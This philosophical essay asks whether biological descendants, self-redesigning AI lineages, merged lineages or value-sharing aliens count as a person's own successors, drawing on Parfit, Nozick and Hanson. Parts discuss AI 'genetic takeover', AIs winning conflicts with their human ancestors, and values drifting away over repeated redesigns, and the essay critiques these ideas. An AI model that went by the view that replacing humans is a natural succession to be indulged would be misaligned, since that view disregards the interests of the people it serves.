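# Who counts as one's descendants: causal ancestry, genetic relation and shared values as reasons to care about future successors

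## The question, its terms and four test cases

Concern for descendants is the special concern people have for the children, grandchildren and later generations who come from them. It is one kind of partiality, which *The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022) defines as the special concern we show for ourselves and for people with whom we stand in some special personal relationship. Hardly anyone questions a person's special concern for their own child, but philosophers have asked what justifies concern for descendants, how far into the future it reaches and whether it depends on biology. A newer dispute is about machines. The economist Robin Hanson holds, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), that future AIs are "literally our descendants". The underlying question is which successors a person has reason to care about as her own. A successor is whatever comes after an agent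 and takes over some of its role, whether or not it descends from the agent.

### Ada and her four candidates

Suppose Ada, who is alive today, has a daughter and has published a few essays. In the far future there are four candidates to be her successor.

- **A.** Her biological great-grandchildren many generations on.
- **B.** A machine lineage. A company she never worked for built the first version and trained it partly on texts like hers. Each version then designed the next, through a hundred redesigns.
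- **C.** The merger of that machine lineage with a rival one, so that a single successor has both behind it.
- **D.** A civilisation that arose elsewhere, without any contact with Earth, and that happens to share her values.

A lineage is a series of things in which each later member comes, at least in part, from an earlier one. A redesign is a step in a lineage at which someone or something deliberately makes the next member different from the one before. Human reproduction has involved little redesign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that human parents have limited influence over their children's character and do not pass on acquired skills and knowledge by inheritance, but that neither limit need apply to a machine that reproduces. They trace the idea behind candidate B to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an AI able to understand its own design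 could create a more intelligent successor, which could do the same in turn.

Ada brought her daughter into the world, gave her half her DNA, taught her much of what she values and loves her. Because all four relations are present, the daughter's case can't show which of them makes a successor one's own. They do not all occur together in the four candidates, and each relation suggests a criterion. On a causal criterion, a successor is Ada's own if she helped to bring it about and passed some of her features on to it. A genetic criterion requires that it inherit DNA from her, not just have similar DNA. A criterion of shared values requires that it want or value the same things she does for their own sake, either now or after reflection. On a criterion of attachment, a successor is hers if it belongs to something she is attached to, such as her family, her species or a tradition, even if she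 can't justify the attachment any further.

### Three questions in one word

People who argue about the word "descendant" are often arguing about different questions. One is whether candidate B is a descendant of Ada's at all. Another is whether being a descendant gives Ada any reason to care about it. A third is how strong that reason is, compared with her reasons to care about her neighbours or about strangers in another country.

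These are independent of each other. Hanson defends his usage in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, and a reader who replied to him there was willing to let him extend the word to both machines and people. But the reader objected that many people want biological descendants because instinct and culture have taught them to, and that using the word more widely does not show that this preference would or should extend to everything the word then covers. Conversely, someone could deny that the civilisation in D descends from Ada in any sense and still maintain that she has reason to regard it as her own.

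Even within a family, the claim that a relationship gives someone a reason to care needs an argument. In *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations* (1998), Diane Jeske asks why being her mother's daughter, which she did not choose, should mean that she owes her mother more than she owes people in general. Lange sorts the answers by their proposed source of the reason. Some views appeal to the projects that shape a person's life, others to the value of personal relationships, and others to the value of the individuals themselves. On this last kind of view, the relationship is only a background condition that lets the individuals' value count as a reason for this particular agent.

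Ada's reasons to care about the four candidates depend on which of these views is right. She will never meet a member of any of them, so a view based entirely on shared history and intimacy gives her little reason to care, even about her distant great-grandchildren. A view based on projects might give her more reason, if she cares about a project that others could carry on. But Lange records a standard objection that a person may drop a project without wronging anyone, which makes it hard to see how projects could explain what parents owe their children.

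### Partial and impartial reasons

A partial reason is a reason to care that someone has because of her own relation to the thing cared about. An impartial reason holds for everyone alike. Philosophers usually call these agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, terms that Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out a formal test that goes back to Thomas Nagel, and in Ada's case it comes to this. Let *p* be any person and *X* any act, and compare two principles:

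- If *X* will make someone's life go better, then *p* has reason to do *X*.
- If *X* will make the life of a descendant of *p* go better, then *p* has reason to do *X*.

Both principles apply to everybody, but only the condition about descendants mentions *p* again, so that whether Ada has a reason depends on who she is. A reason that fits the condition about "someone" is impartial. If Ada helps her daughter only because this will make someone happier, she would have had just as much reason to help a stranger who stood to gain as much.

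This is why only partial reasons can make descent matter in itself. An impartial carer considers how well a being's life goes and what would improve it, not who made the being. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state a version of this as a principle about moral status, that is, about whether and how far a being counts for its own sake: if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status. It also doesn't matter that the beings are in the future. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom holds that we have moral reason not to set something up today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow. So A, B, C and D have equal standing for an impartial carer, provided that their members have lives that can go well or badly, which is a large assumption for machines.

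Descent can still matter to someone who cares impartially, as a means to the good of all. Lange describes Peter Railton's view that people should promote the good of all, and that looking after those close to them turns out to be a good way to do so. If looking after them did not have these good effects, this reason for doing it would disappear. One could also hold that it is good for everyone that lineages continue. That would be an impartial reason that refers to descent, but it would give Ada no more reason to favour her own lineage than her neighbour's.

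A person can have partial reasons to care more about some people without thinking less of others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that parents have duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like it, and that the creators or owners of an artificial mind might have such duties to it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not believe that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone else ought to put her first.

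Philosophers have long disagreed about whether partial reasons are fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Henry Sidgwick's claim that, from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than any other's. Nagel accepts the claim but doubts the conclusion Sidgwick drew from it, because the claim does not settle whether a person with her own life to live must reason from that point of view. Partialists hold that some partiality is morally admirable and does not reduce to anything impartial. Impartialists either reject such partiality or explain it by impartial standards, for instance by arguing that rules everyone could accept would let parents favour their children. Lillehammer suggests that in the ethics of reproduction both perspectives are fundamental and neither reduces to the other. If thoroughgoing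 impartialists are right, no successor would be Ada's own in any sense that mattered in itself, so her question needs a longer answer only if partialists are at least partly right.

People might have these reasons jointly without having them individually. Mogensen imagines two parents, strangers to each other, whose children are drowning beside a third person whom neither parent knows. The parents can save exactly two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet it seems that together they have most reason to save both children. Mogensen uses the case to argue that everyone now alive might jointly have partial reasons towards the next generation as a whole. Someone might argue the same about candidate B, because humanity produced it even if Ada did not. Whether a reason that belongs to humanity would make B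 *hers* is a separate question.

### How strong a reason

Suppose descent does give Ada a partial reason. Lange distinguishes several things the strength of that reason could mean: how much she must sacrifice for her relatives, whether their claims take precedence when she cannot help everyone, and how readily those claims override other duties, such as the duty not to harm. Parfit thought that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harms. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley that you can divert from five people onto one. Many think it permissible to divert it, but the reasons against doing so seem far stronger if the one person is your own child.

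Distance in time raises a problem of its own. If Ada may care more for her children than for her grandchildren, and more for them than for the next generation, it is tempting to conclude that her remote descendants hardly count. Parfit saw the mistake in this, and Mogensen accepts the correction. What fades is only the extra concern, a top-up on what Ada owes to everyone. Write the weight she gives to a descendant *n* generations on as

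w(n) = 1 + t(n),

where 1 is the weight of a stranger and t(n) is the top-up, which shrinks towards zero but never falls below it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a child counts ten times as much as a stranger, so that t(1) = 9, and that the top-up halves with each generation. By the twentieth generation, some five hundred years on, it has shrunk to 9/2¹⁹, or about 0.00002. That descendant counts almost exactly as much as a stranger, and no less.

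A constant yearly discount has a different effect. Mogensen takes the rate of 1.5 per cent that the economist William Nordhaus used in work on climate policy. Over 500 years, it divides a person's weight by 1.015⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 1,710. Since a descendant must not count for less than a living stranger, anyone who accepts this result has to value a benefit to one of their own people now above the same benefit to 1,710 strangers now. Mogensen finds this degree of clan loyalty excessive, and it is hard to disagree. The top-up model leaves open what kinship is, and he expressly declines to make it biological, so the same formula could describe concern for a machine lineage, if such a lineage qualified for the top-up at all.

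A reason to care about someone may also be weak because that individual does not exist yet. In *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, Douglas considers a couple who win £10,000 and set it aside for the education of a child they have not yet conceived, when they could have given it to poor children who are already alive. Common sense seems to permit this as freely as it permits favouring an existing child, but the usual justifications for partiality fit this case badly. The couple have not agreed to look after this child or begun to create it. Douglas argues that they also cannot love it in the ordinary way, because love attaches to a particular individual, and which child they will have still depends on choices that nobody has made. He concludes that either the reasons really are weaker before conception or philosophers have missed some of them. Ada's concern for A, B and C faces much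 the same difficulty. The members of D might already exist, but she could not identify any of them.

### Chains and degrees

Every candidate except D stands at the end of a long chain from Ada, so it matters whether a relation can weaken or fail along the way. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. Being an ancestor is transitive, but being a parent is not. Some relations, such as resemblance, come in degrees, while others either hold or don't.

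The standard illustration comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. A University of Kentucky course handout on Parfit explains connectedness as direct psychological links, such as remembering what an earlier person did or carrying out what that person intended. Connectedness comes in degrees and is not transitive. Ada at eighty may remember being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered being twenty, but at eighty she no longer remembers being twenty. Continuity is made up of overlapping chains of such links and is transitive, so it can hold between Ada at eighty and Ada at twenty even without a direct memory.

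The relations that bear on Ada's successors differ in the same two respects.

| Relation | Does it pass down a chain? | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Genealogical descent (being a child, a child's child and so on) | Yes | No |
| Genetic relation | Not always, since an ancestor's DNA can drop out on the way | Yes |
| Causal ancestry | Not always, since later members may keep none of the original features | Yes |
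| Shared values | Exact agreement does, approximate agreement does not | Yes |
| Attachment | No | Yes |

The entry on approximate agreement matters a great deal for candidate B. Suppose that each redesign preserves 99 per cent of what the previous version valued and that lost values never return. After a hundred redesigns, about 37 per cent of the original values remain (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each redesign preserves 95 per cent, about 0.6 per cent remain. Most of the original values can therefore disappear without any version noticing a sharp break from the one before it.

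If a relation comes in degrees, it can be hard to say where it ends. Parfit (1982) observed that a nation's survival just consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics. These are partly matters of degree, and when they hold only to a middling extent, there may be no answer to whether the same nation still exists. An all-or-nothing relation avoids this problem but cannot explain why concern should fade. Ada's descendant in the twentieth generation is as much her genealogical descendant as her daughter is, so if her reasons to care weaken over the generations, something other than descent itself must explain why.

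If a relation does not pass down the chain, each agent may have reason to care about the next even though Ada has no reason to care about the last. Mogensen sees nothing irrational in this pattern among human generations, because each generation consists of different people with their own loyalties. The ninety-ninth version in B could then have a partial reason, which Ada lacks, to care about the hundredth.

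## Thought experiments about division, fusion and gradual change

Ada's great-grandchildren branch into many lines, the machine lineage in B changes gradually, and C comes from a merger. Philosophers have mostly studied these processes in imaginary cases about a single person. In *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) used such cases to ask what people care about when they care about their own survival. He concluded that what matters is having certain links to someone in the future, such as passing on memories, intentions and character, rather than being the same person as them. If he is right, similar links might give Ada a reason to care about successors who are not her.

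### The argument from division

Parfit took his central case from David Wiggins. A surgeon divides a person's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the original person's character and seem to remember her life. Parfit set out the argument again at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). With Ada as the patient, it runs as follows.

1. If a surgeon moved Ada's whole brain into another body, Ada would survive, because the person who woke up would have her character and memories.
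2. Real people have survived the destruction of half of the brain.
3. So Ada would survive if the surgeon moved one half of her brain and the other half perished.
4. When both halves go into new bodies, Ada has the same relation to each resulting person as she would have if only that half had survived. Neither relation lacks anything that survival requires.
5. But one person cannot be identical with two different people. Because the two are exactly alike at first, nothing could make Ada one of them and not the other. The best description is that neither of them is Ada.
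6. So Ada's identity ends, yet she has lost nothing worth caring about. Identity is therefore not what matters in survival.

One could try to avoid the conclusion by claiming that Ada survives as both people. Parfit considers several versions of this claim. If the two are really one person with two bodies and a divided mind, then two strangers who play tennis years later might be one person playing against herself. If they are different people who together make up Ada, a duel between them would involve three people, and it is unclear how many would remain after one of them died. Parfit finds these descriptions intelligible but thinks they distort the concept of a person too much. It is also hard to regard division as equivalent to death. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. Regarding division as death is like regarding a drug that doubles one's years of life as fatal. The extra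 years in division are still years of life, although they run side by side.

He also puts the result as a formula:

PI = R + U.

Here PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R holds between the person and only one future person. Parfit argues that most of the value of PI must come from R, because the existence of a second resulting person does not change the intrinsic nature of Ada's relation to the first. U may still matter a little. If Ada most wants to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both resulting people to write it, and her partner could not give each of them undivided attention. But if she wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each could take up one career.

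The argument depends on the view, which Parfit calls reductionism in *The Unimportance of Identity*, that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of thoughts, experiences and other events. Someone who believes that each person is an indivisible soul can reply that Ada's soul might go with one half of the brain, so that one of the two people is Ada even though nobody could find out which. Parfit allows that a view like this might have been true but finds no good evidence for it. He cites, as evidence against it, patients who had two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the connection between the hemispheres of their brains. He concedes that surgeons may never be able to divide the lower brain, but this is a smaller problem than it seems because he uses the case to find out what people believe about survival and whether those beliefs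 are defensible.

### Rival claimants and ordinary self-concern

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that whether a future person is Ada should depend only on that person's relation to Ada, not on what happens to anybody else, and that it should not depend on a trivial fact. Parfit finds both requirements plausible but argues that no plausible criterion of identity meets them both. He imagines that surgeons have put one half of his brain into Jack's body and are taking the other half to Bill in another wing of the hospital. The person in Jack's body is Parfit if somebody drops the other half on a concrete floor, but not if the second operation succeeds, even though the person in Jack's body is the same either way. Parfit's solution is to ask whether his relation to this person contains what matters, instead of whether this person is him. The answer to that question depends only on the relation.

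Robert Nozick, by contrast, made identity depend on rivals in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his closest-continuer theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if its features causally depend on the earlier thing's features, it is close enough to the earlier thing, and nothing else is at least as close. One of his examples is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. In the example, three of its twenty members go on meeting in Istanbul and hear that all the others are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine others have been meeting in America. The larger group has the better claim to be the Vienna Circle. When Ada divides, the two resulting people are equally close to her, so neither is Ada. If one of them had kept much less of her character, the other would have been Ada.

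A closest-continuer view makes sense for a role that only one party can fill, but not for descent. When Ada has a second child, the first is no less her child. Suppose she sees her human great-grandchildren and the machine lineage in B as rivals to be humanity's successor. On a closest-continuer view, B's claim might fail while the great-grandchildren's line survives and succeed once it dies out, although B has not changed. If Ada has a reason to care about B because of how B is related to her, that reason can hardly depend on whether a rival survives.

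David Lewis tried to show that continuity and identity both matter. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he holds that a case of division involves two people all along, who share the first part of their lives as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. Each is therefore identical with one of the people who exist after the operation. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that the claim that continuity matters and the claim that identity matters cannot both be true. The dispute makes little difference to Ada's question, because Lewis agreed that mental continuity or connectedness matters.

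In several papers, including *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), Mark Johnston defended ordinary self-concern against Parfit's argument. He thinks that people's special concern for themselves does not rest on a belief in souls or any other deep fact of identity, so they need not give it up on learning that there is no such fact. Parfit argues that identity consists in physical and psychological continuities, so whatever importance it has must come from them. Johnston reverses the order of explanation. He holds that people care about their own futures, and that the continuities matter because they ordinarily make up a person's continued existence. He accepts that someone about to divide could reasonably extend her self-concern to both of the resulting people. But he treats division as an exception, and argues that a reasonable response to it does not show that identity is unimportant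 in all normal cases.

An obvious reply is that if Ada may extend her self-concern to these two people but not to a stranger, something about her relation to them must justify this, most naturally the continuity that Parfit describes. Johnston could answer that continuity justifies the extension only because it comes so close to survival. It is hard to say who is right, but the answer affects Ada's reasons to care about distant successors. If continuity matters in itself, a little of it in a distant successor gives her a small reason to care. If it matters only when it comes close to survival, a little of it may give her no reason at all, and any special concern for her great-grandchildren must have another source.

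### Descendants that the structure cannot tell apart

The tie between two equally good successors has a formal counterpart in Shkrob's preprint *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026). Shkrob asks how much one can prove about succession before choosing a criterion for it. His motivating cases are AI systems that developers fine-tune, distil or copy, but he means the framework to cover legal, institutional and biological lineages too.

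He starts with the states of a lineage and the modifications that lead from one state to another. Each state x has a set C(x) of features that might carry on, such as the honesty of an AI system or a legal obligation of a company. For a modification f that leads from x to y, a relation R_f pairs features at x with the features at y that count as their descendants. The descendants of a feature γ under f, which Shkrob calls its lift, are

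R_f(γ) = {δ in C(y) : (γ, δ) is in R_f}.

To follow γ through several modifications, one takes the descendants of its descendants, and so on. Along any finite path, γ has exactly one of three statuses:

- **Dead:** at some stage it has no descendant.
- **Preserved:** at every stage it has exactly one.
- **Diluted:** at every stage it has at least one, and at some stage it has more than one.

A dead feature stays dead, because nothing is left that could have descendants. A diluted feature stays diluted even if all but one of its descendants later disappear, because the status describes its whole history. A feature that carries over perfectly into two copies of a system also counts as diluted, so the term does not imply weakening. The user of the framework decides which features count as descendants of which. Whether a real system has kept its honesty is an empirical question that the framework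 does not settle.

Suppose a developer copies an AI system, so that its honesty has one descendant in each copy, and somebody must decide which copy inherits the original's position. A rule for deciding is structural if it uses only the pattern of states, modifications and relations and ignores arbitrary names. Suppose also that swapping the two descendants throughout the description leaves this pattern exactly the same. A structural rule must then give the same answers before and after the swap. But if it accepted only the left-hand descendant before the swap, it would have to accept only the right-hand one afterwards. A structural rule must therefore treat the two alike.

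Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The polynomial x² + 1 has no simpler factors with real coefficients, but over the complex numbers it splits into (x − i)(x + i). Exchanging i and −i leaves the algebra unchanged, so mathematicians have to choose which one to call "the" square root of −1.

He acknowledges that the result follows directly from the definition of a structural rule. It also depends on symmetry between the copies. Two copies of a real system will usually differ somewhere, such as in the machines they run on, and a description that includes the difference may not be symmetric. Even so, the result makes more precise Parfit's question about what could make him one of the people resulting from division and not the other. Choosing a single heir requires something from outside the structure, such as a contract or a lottery. As Shkrob points out, the demand for a single heir is a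 further norm. Ada does not need it if two successors can both be her own.

### How links fade down a chain

In Shkrob's framework, a descendant of a descendant is always a descendant. Continuity works the same way, since two chains of overlapping links joined end to end make a longer chain. Connectedness fades along a chain, because it requires a particular memory, intention or trait to last from one end to the other.

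In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives a rough threshold for strong psychological connectedness. A person today and a person tomorrow are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct psychological links as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity requires a chain in which every step meets this threshold.

A simple model shows how quickly the original links can disappear. Let a machine have 1,000 features, and let each redesign replace 50 of them at random with new ones. Every version then shares 950 features with the one before it. The expected number of original features left after n redesigns is

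1,000 × 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 488 after 14 redesigns and about 99 after 45. How fast they disappear depends heavily on how much each redesign keeps:

| Share of links kept at each step | Steps until less than half remain | Steps until less than a tenth remain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 230 |
| 95% | 14 | 45 |
| 80% | 4 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

If neighbours start with the normal number of links, the last row shows the least that Parfit would count as strong connectedness. A lineage could therefore lose more than 99.9 per cent of its original features in ten steps and still be continuous by his definition, so continuity alone guarantees very little about what a distant successor will be like.

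The model assumes that changes fall evenly on old and new features and that lost features never return, but neither has to be true. If designers protect 200 of the original 1,000 features and replace 50 of the others each time, about 244 of the original features remain after 45 redesigns. The number never falls below 200, however long the lineage, as long as designers keep protecting those features. Having each version endorse the changes it makes would not be enough to preserve them, since every version might endorse the loss of another 50.

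If the links fade gradually, Parfit's Combined Spectrum gives a reason not to look for the redesign at which the lineage stops being Ada's. The spectrum is a range of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace more and more of the cells in Parfit's brain and body with different ones. It runs from replacing nothing to destroying him and building a replica of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. The resulting person is clearly Parfit at the first end and clearly not at the other. If every case in between had an answer, replacing a few particular cells would have to make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover which cells they were. Parfit finds this much harder to believe than that the question "Would this person be me?" is empty in the middle cases, meaning that one could know everything that happens without answering it.

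The operations in the Combined Spectrum are alternatives, whereas the versions of B come one after another. But the same reasoning applies if the relation that makes a successor Ada's own comes in degrees. Someone could still draw a line at the fiftieth redesign. Parfit allows such decisions, but he notes that an arbitrary line cannot justify treating the cases on either side of it very differently.

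### Beings that divide and fuse

Parfit imagined beings who are just like people except that they reproduce by dividing, to show the difference between psychological continuity and connectedness. The original being's relation to each of its two immediate successors is as good as survival. Over later divisions, memories fade, new ambitions replace fulfilled ones and traits change. After four divisions, there may be no direct psychological links to the original being. Parfit remarks that the original being is as close to its immediate successors as he is to himself tomorrow, and as distant from a successor four divisions later as he is from his great-great-grandson.

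These beings need words for both continuity and connectedness. Parfit suggests that the founder call anyone in its tree a "descendant self", which implies only continuity. "One of my future selves" implies connectedness, which comes in degrees. Looking back, a being might speak of its most recent self, a distant self, or someone who was hardly one of its past selves. If no direct links remain, the earlier being is only an ancestral self.

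Continuity holds along a single line of descent, not between separate branches. Brueckner had argued that if two people are each continuous with the original, they must be continuous with each other. Parfit (1993) replied that the chain between them would have to run back to the original and then forward again, and continuity is transitive only in one direction of time. This raises a doubt about candidate B, which the company trained partly on texts *like* Ada's. If Ada and the machines both got their ideas from the same older writers, she is more like their sibling than their ancestor.

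In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman argues that causal connection matters more than resemblance. A scanned photograph of the Empire State Building, for example, is still a picture of that building after heavy distortion, because of where it came from. He applies this view to a story in which Parfit imagines a scanner that makes a perfect replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a few days to live. Parfit holds that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will carry on his life. Velleman objects that although the two are very similar, neither can inherit any trace of the other's experiences after the split.

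If the same goes for successors, Ada has no reason to care about the civilisation in D just because it resembles her, but she might have reason to care about a much altered descendant of hers. However, Velleman is writing about first-person concern, and a further argument is needed to show that concern for successors has the same basis. Parfit also requires a cause, but he would accept any kind.

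Parfit also imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. If partners are never related, the number of a being's ancestral selves doubles with each year back and exceeds a million after twenty years (2²⁰). He notes that there may be pairs of dates where everyone who lived before the earlier date is an ancestral self of everyone who lives after the later one. The term "descendant self" then applies too widely to be of much use. The same would be true of lineages that merge often. If everyone alive today is an ancestor of every later successor, ancestry gives Ada no reason to prefer one successor to another.

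Parfit also describes beings whose psychological links fade without division or fusion. Their bodies last forever, but their memories and characters slowly change. They could call themselves immortal, but a listener would then learn almost nothing from their use of "I", since the speaker might remember nothing of what "I" did long ago. Parfit thinks it better for them to speak of successive selves and suggests that people could do the same. People could choose whether to say "I" or "a descendant self", but their choice would not change how strong the psychological links are.

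### Fusion with someone unlike oneself

Parfit describes a single fusion in which two people's bodies grow into one while both are unconscious, and one person wakes up. That person can remember both lives from the inside and need not lose any memories. Characters and desires are harder to combine. Compatible ones both survive. If one person likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person will have both tastes and both plans. Incompatible desires cancel out if they are equally strong; otherwise the stronger one survives in a weaker form. If one person hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

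Parfit thinks it less absurd to regard fusion as death than to regard division as death, because the person who wakes up after fusion is not wholly like either of the originals. But he points out that many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics and desires, and he thinks only the very self-satisfied would call this dying. He adds that people could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose whom to marry, perhaps after a trial. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival can have degrees.

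Both comparisons work best when the partners are alike or have chosen each other. Ada has no say in the merger that produces C, and the rival lineage might oppose the things she cares about most. On Parfit's account, opposing values can cancel out in a fusion, so C could remember everything and yet be indifferent to exactly those things. C would still have many links to Ada's side, but they would be little comfort to someone who cared mainly about her causes. Counting links is not enough here because it matters which ones survive, and how to merge two sets of values is a separate problem.

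Shkrob's statuses do not help with C, because they record only how lineages branch forward. If two features both have δ as their only descendant, each counts as preserved, even though the distinction between them is lost. Shkrob says that the framework does not classify convergence. A successor that combines two predecessors would need relations with more than one source, an extension he outlines without proof.

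### From one person's survival to a lineage of different people

Parfit begins with a concern that almost nobody disputes, a person's concern for her own survival. He then describes a case in which only identity is missing and argues that the concern should remain. Ada's relation to her daughter gives the argument no such starting point. Her daughter does not remember Ada's experiences from the inside, and Ada cannot get her daughter to do something just by intending it. A person about to divide, by contrast, can form intentions that both of the resulting people will inherit and carry out unless they change their minds. Ada and her daughter may share traits and convictions, but they are far apart in the ways that matter in survival, and a replica of Ada would be much closer to her. Yet the daughter is the clearest example of a successor whom Ada has reason to care about as her own, so the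 links that matter in survival cannot be what makes a child one's own.

The points about the form of the relations do carry over. If Ada has a reason to care about a successor because of how they are related, a second successor related to her in the same way does not take that reason away. If the relation consists in particular features that one generation passes to the next, it will fade unless something protects those features.

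Parfit also warns against resting too much on an all-or-nothing relation. He thinks it is only a superficial truth that all of a person's compatriots are equally her compatriots, because the unity of a nation is a matter of degree, and he denies that this truth can support a good argument for nationalism. He meant this as a parallel to the claim that all the parts of a person's future are equally hers, but it also applies to Ada's family. Even though all her descendants are equally hers, it does not follow that she should care about them equally.

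Parfit hoped that accepting his view of survival would make people less egoistic and less afraid of distant death. But he also asked whether it would weaken loyalty to other people and love for them, and he quoted David Hume's warning that philosophical reflections cannot diminish vicious passions without diminishing virtuous ones. Ada's daughter at sixty will have only loose links to the girl Ada knows now. If loose links justify less concern for one's own later life, they would seem to justify less concern for a daughter's later life too. Few parents would accept that conclusion, and on Johnston's view they do not have to.

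## Evolutionary theory and the claim that machines built by others are descendants

Parfit's links do not explain why Ada's daughter counts as her descendant. A simpler explanation is that the daughter inherits features from Ada and can pass them on. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race's "artificial progeny" had replaced it.

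Moravec pointed out that when people die, their genes usually survive in new combinations in their children and other relatives, but much of what they have learned and thought is lost. Culture saves part of it in other people's nervous systems, in libraries and increasingly in computers, but it still needs human beings to keep it going. He expected machines to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, after which culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, because DNA would have lost the evolutionary race to a new competitor.

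Moravec's mind children would inherit human culture but no human genes. He thought they would be able to think and act as people do, however inhuman they might be in physical or mental detail. In his later book *Robot*, as quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, he adds that they will learn our skills and share our goals and values. In a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates. He called this parallel with evolution loose, and a parallel does not establish descent. The histories of Earth and of the civilisation in D, for example, might run in parallel although neither came from the other.

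### Hanson's argument step by step

Moravec was mainly making predictions. Hanson draws a conclusion about how people should regard such machines. He insists that he is using "descendant" literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. His article in Quillette and his essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* together give this argument:

1. Some things tend to cause later things that resemble them and have the same tendency. Where this is possible, selection spreads the tendency. The later things are descendants.
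2. DNA is only one carrier of such features. A person's "genes", in Hanson's broad sense, are whatever parts of her code for her own behaviour and that of her descendants. In humans, most of them are now in culture.
3. Developers are giving AIs many of these cultural features, such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy.
4. AIs that help to build new AIs will tend to pass the features on.
5. So future AIs are descendants of people alive today.
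6. Selection favours wariness of rivals who exist at the same time, even similar ones, and indulgence of descendants, even very different ones.
7. Future AIs do not exist yet, so they are not rivals.
8. So anyone whose instincts tell her to fight them because they are strange is making an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson says in one piece that culture became the main carrier of features at least ten thousand years ago, and in the other that it did so many hundreds of thousands of years ago. The argument doesn't depend on either date, because culture plainly passes features on today.

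Hanson supports the more important claim, that future AIs are not rivals, with an analogy. He imagines someone who wants to ban leaving Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson replies that nobody lives in space yet and that both populations would descend from people now alive, so evolution gives no general reason for hostility to one of them. He grants in passing that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space.

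This concession matters for Ada because her human great-grandchildren in A might do much worse if they had to compete with the machines in B for land and energy. She could then oppose B without any fear of strangeness. She would be choosing between two sets of successors, both of which Hanson counts as descendants.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a memetics blog, makes a related objection. Memetics treats culture as a collection of memes, units that copy themselves from mind to mind. According to the post, humans have several independent pathways of inheritance, each with its own generations, so whether AIs are descendants depends on the lineage. They probably inherit memes from people, but they do not inherit human DNA unless somebody takes considerable trouble to preserve it. The post therefore treats hostility to AIs as competition between lineages, not as an evolutionary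 mistake.

Genetic and cultural inheritance need separate treatment because selection on DNA can work against care for cultural descendants while cultural selection favours it. Suppose a gene inclines some members of a species to adopt infants at random from the whole population, and a tenth of the population carries it. On average, a tenth of the adopted infants carry it too, whereas a carrier's own child has at least an even chance of inheriting it. Saving the adopted infants therefore does not make the gene more common, and adopting reduces the carriers' own reproduction, so selection on DNA works against the gene. But if adopted infants learn the habit of adopting from those who raise them, nearly all of them may acquire it, and it can spread as culture. Evolutionary theory describes both processes but does not determine which lineage Ada should side with.

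In *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), Hanson expects AIs to win conflicts with their human ancestors, as younger generations have usually won conflicts with older ones, and he observes that ancestors nevertheless made great sacrifices for their descendants. In *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026), he compares AIs to children who need discipline before they can join civilisation as free adults. One reader replied that children cannot become unimaginably smarter than their parents. Past conflicts between generations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the parents who lost usually still had human descendants, and the younger side never replaced the whole human line.

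### A definition that covers pebbles

Hanson accepts that his definition covers a great deal. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in a similar direction, the later pebbles are technically your descendants. But they share very few features with you, and friction soon stops them, so he compares them to infertile mules. An avalanche lasts longer, and the cascade from a nuclear bomb longer still, but both end. A computer virus that copies itself also starts a lineage, and if it can alter its copies, that lineage may last longer and so be more valuable. A novel has some similarity to its author, and if it leads other people to write similar novels, those people and their novels are her descendants too. By this standard, any stranger who imitates Ada's essays is already her descendant.

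Because so many things count as descendants, Hanson ranks them by how much they deserve indulgence. Those that deserve it most inherit more of your features, need your support most, hurt your other descendants least, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will rank high because they are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can.

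The four standards can conflict. A newborn great-grandchild badly needs support, while the hundredth version of B may need none. The lineage most likely to spread everywhere may also do the most harm to the others. If B endangers A, Hanson's ranking gives Ada a reason to withhold indulgence from B, so the ranking cannot support indulgence of AIs in general.

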